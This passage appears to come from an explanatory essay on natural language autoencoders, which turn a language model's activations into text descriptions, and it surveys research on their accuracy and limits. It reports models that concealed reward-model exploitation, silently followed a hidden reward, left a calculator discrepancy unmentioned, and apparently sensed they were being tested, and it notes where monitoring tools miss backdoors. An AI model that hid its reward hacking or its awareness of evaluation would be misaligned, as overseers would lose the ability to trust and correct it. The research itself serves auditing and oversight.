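Adding a pattern that contains "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its internal states. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and applied the resulting difference to the model, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction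 to do so. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The method has also helped to explain a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the model began writing it, and often before the user had given any plausible clue. This suggested that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

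In a more formal test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. The model had been trained on fake research about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit these supposed flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting the flaws. With natural language autoencoders, it could do so without seeing any of the model's training data, something it could not reliably do with earlier tools.

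The result depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not reward models. The information in the successful descriptions may also not have come entirely from the activations, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the corrupted model and so already had the fake research in its weights.

### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model pick out the checkable claims in many descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. A claim that recurred at several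 neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions were false, and that share stayed roughly the same during training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Deleting a true claim from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any single claim was true.

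All of these checks concerned claims about the text the model had read. A reader can check "the applicant has high debt" against her application form, but the form would not show whether "the model regards her job as insecure" is true. Nobody knows whether the verbaliser makes up claims about the model's internal states more or less often than claims about the text.

An alternative is to train a model to answer questions about activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. Researchers train them on cases where the answer is already known, because the researchers wrote the instructions that the original model was following. An auditor could ask an oracle whether the lender's model had represented the applicant's postcode, instead of hoping that a description would mention it.

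But the question can suggest a false answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained the model's answer with an invented story about making brand names memorable. A mention of Russian when nobody has asked about languages is therefore better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

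Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, add that a wrong answer from an oracle is hard to diagnose, because the oracle may have failed to read the information from the activation or may have read it and then answered badly. A description written before any question is asked at least lets an auditor see what the reading step produced.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

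*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, makes the most direct criticism of the method, which is that its training rewards descriptions for identifying a state even if they don't characterise it. A description identifies a state if it gives enough information to pick it out from others, and characterises the state if it says what the state does in the computation. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him in a line-up and still be wrong about what he did. Rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it.

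Their example is a state that becomes active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose it occurs while the lender's model is writing a refusal letter, and compare three descriptions:

| Description | What should happen if someone weakens the state |
|---|---|
| The state is active on words like "sorry" | No prediction |
| The state is active on words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news | The letter becomes blunter |
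| The state is active on words like "sorry", and the model is estimating the reader's social class | The letter depends less on the reader's apparent class |

If the mention of "sorry" is all the reconstructor needs, the three descriptions earn the same reward. An experimenter could tell them apart by weakening the state, because they predict different results. In practice, the extra words would probably change the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the verbaliser would then be rewarded for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the words were true.

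The developers advise users to look for recurring themes, treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, and they never claimed that a good reconstruction proves a description true. They checked their own descriptions by changing activations in the rabbit experiment and by searching the training data in the case of the unexpected Russian. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

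Šekrst and Geld accept all this, but argue that the checks are missing where they matter most. An important use of the method is detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected anything. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic, and changed as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from suspicion.

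These results are good evidence that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But that state could represent artificial wording or an exam-like format rather than a belief about being tested, since a state of either kind would respond to the same changes. There is no independent record of the model's beliefs that could show which it is. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model expresses openly. In a test that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing, partly because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant sentences.

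The objection does not show that most descriptions of what states do are false. A verbaliser could get many of them right because it began as a copy of a capable model. It does show that the FVE is no evidence for them, so their support has to come from elsewhere. Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for this:

- **Independence:** a check must be able to refute the description, and the verbaliser's training must not have been able to adapt to it. Changing the state and watching the output is such a check.
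- **Reference:** the words that identify a state and the words that claim to say what it does should appear in separate fields, so that readers know which of them the reconstruction supports.
- **Stakes:** the more harm a wrong description could do, the more evidence it needs. Users should also see how often the checkable claims are false, and treat that rate as the minimum for claims they cannot check.

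The rabbit experiment suggests a fairly easy way to apply the first condition. A researcher edits the clause about what the state does and runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, she marks the clause as unverified. If it does, she adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. This is a sensible screening test, but passing it would not prove the clause. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the model's choice of number, but the state behind that choice could have been a belief about the reward or just a record of the instructions.

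### True accounts against false ones

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measured how much a description helps to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. This single-author draft used one publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and real conversations with a chatbot.

The reconstructor turned each of two competing accounts into an activation, and the account whose activation was closer to the real one was judged better. This test favours the method, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and its output was compared with the real activation, whereas a human reader would have neither that training nor the real activation for comparison.

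Denamganaï first compared the description of each of 40 conversations with descriptions of eight others. The judge picked the right description in all 320 comparisons. An outside model then wrote alternatives that each changed one claim in the original. For example, it changed the user's concern in one description from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The judge picked the original in only 60.2% of these comparisons, averaged over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

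The size of the reconstruction errors helps to explain the result. They are angles between the rebuilt activation and the real one, and each kind of change increased them by a different amount on average:

| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replacement by another conversation's description | 23.86° |

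The reconstructor was thus more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim. Denamganaï also considered whether the pair had developed a private dialect that made text from outside the pair hard to read. This seems unlikely, because when the outside model rewrote a description without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when given a description of another conversation.

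The experiment may understate how much information the descriptions contain. It treated every original description as true, although such descriptions often include invented details. When the original claim was invented, neither account was correct, which would pull the result towards 50%. The claims were also only about the content of the conversations, so the study did not test whether descriptions of plans or motives do better or worse.

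Still, near-chance performance is expected given how the verbaliser is trained. Its reward depends on how close the reconstruction comes to one activation, and the text never has to rule out a rival account of that activation. "Trademark" and "copyright" lead to almost the same numbers, so the verbaliser gains little by choosing the correct word. Denamganaï proposes adding comparisons between true and false accounts to the training.

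An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, supports the same conclusion. They gave one autoencoder a warm start with implausible claims and another the usual kind. After training, the two rebuilt activations almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first one's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second one's. Nobody had validated the judge, and plausibility is not the same as truth, but a reward for truth would probably not have left such a large gap.

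### Whether the verbaliser only rewrites the text

A verbaliser might work out from the activation what the model had just read and summarise it, producing a convincing description that reveals nothing about the model's processing. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin concluded that the released autoencoders largely do this. Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model, although this lost 20% to 60% of the gain from the main training. Millicent Li and colleagues found that a system given only the conversation could pass existing tests of activation descriptions.

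Some verbalisers also copy the original text into their descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing gave a verbaliser the activations at 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its longest word-for-word quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64.

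In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions reflect a model's activations or only the text it reads. They used models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave each model the same prompts, none of which contained any of these words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompts, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The models that wrote the descriptions had never been trained on these altered models.

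In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) obtained similar evidence by doing arithmetic on activations. In a standard example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to the activation for "queen". Across four models, verbalisers that received such combinations named the expected word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never named the subtracted word. No text corresponds to such a combination, so the verbalisers cannot have been recovering a passage and summarising it.

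A description can also reveal information that the original model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the clues there.

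These experiments refute the strongest form of the worry, because the descriptions carry information from the activations that the text alone does not give. They do not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. "Moon" correctly identifies something in the model's activations, but the word alone doesn't explain how the model used it.

### Training against false claims

Developers can add a reward for accuracy if the standard reward does not favour truth. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the original text and some likely continuations, and adjusted the reward according to how accurate the description's claims were. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, largely because it became vague. One text announced a university event at which students of Korean could win Cornell gift cards. The standard verbaliser placed the event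 at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago, while the version trained for accuracy described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

The extra reward worked better when it was introduced only for a short period at the end of training. Accuracy improved substantially, the descriptions became only a little vaguer, and most other abilities were unaffected. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. The extra reward therefore makes a description more reliable about the applicant's file, but not about why the model refused her.

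Zhao and colleagues train a model to recover the original text from an activation and to prefer versions that preserve its gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised scores for gist by up to 17.1 percentage points and for detail by up to 9.3. It also invented patients' names far less often in clinical summaries. However, it made outputs more repetitive. In one set-up, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The method also aims to recover what the model read rather than explain how the model used it.

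### States that a description may miss

A verbaliser may be unable to put some of what an activation contains into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to name the trigger, even though researchers can detect it in the activations by other methods. The verbaliser starts as a copy of that model, so it may be unable to name the trigger either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not encountered this problem in their audits, but a description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

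Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might omit a fact: the activation may not contain it, training may not reward mentioning it, or the verbaliser may not yet have learned to express it. Surprisingly, descriptions became better early in training at revealing how Qwen3-8B had solved mathematics problems, then became worse while the reconstruction continued to improve. The second reason would explain this, since the verbaliser may have replaced details that helped an auditor with others that were more useful for rebuilding the activation.

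### What the refused applicant would get

Suppose the lender's language model refuses the applicant, and a description of its activation just before the word "refuse" reads, "Loan decision, high debt, recent job change, refusal expected because the job looks insecure." The lender could check the debt and job change against her form, but it would need to test the words after "because" with an intervention before passing them on as a faithful explanation.

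The description is also far from complete, since it covers only one layer at one token. Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in conversations of more than about ten thousand tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that, on three of their four collections of conversations, describing a well-chosen 5% of tokens was almost as likely to reveal a known type of threat as describing every token. That helps an auditor who knows what to look for, but the descriptions may still omit factors that counted against the applicant.

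The method does worst on contrast, because training never rewards the verbaliser for mentioning what would have changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The descriptions' scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes they made to the method helped. They also report a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders and several other methods of reading activations gave no better predictions than the conversation alone. The lender would therefore do better to rerun the application with low debt than to look for the answer in a description.

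As for fit, the descriptions are in English, but in the shorthand of a system trained to predict text, full of fragments and guesses about the next word. The writing also gets worse during training. An engineer might learn from the description above to test how the model treats people in new jobs, but the applicant would need someone to run that test and write to her about the result.
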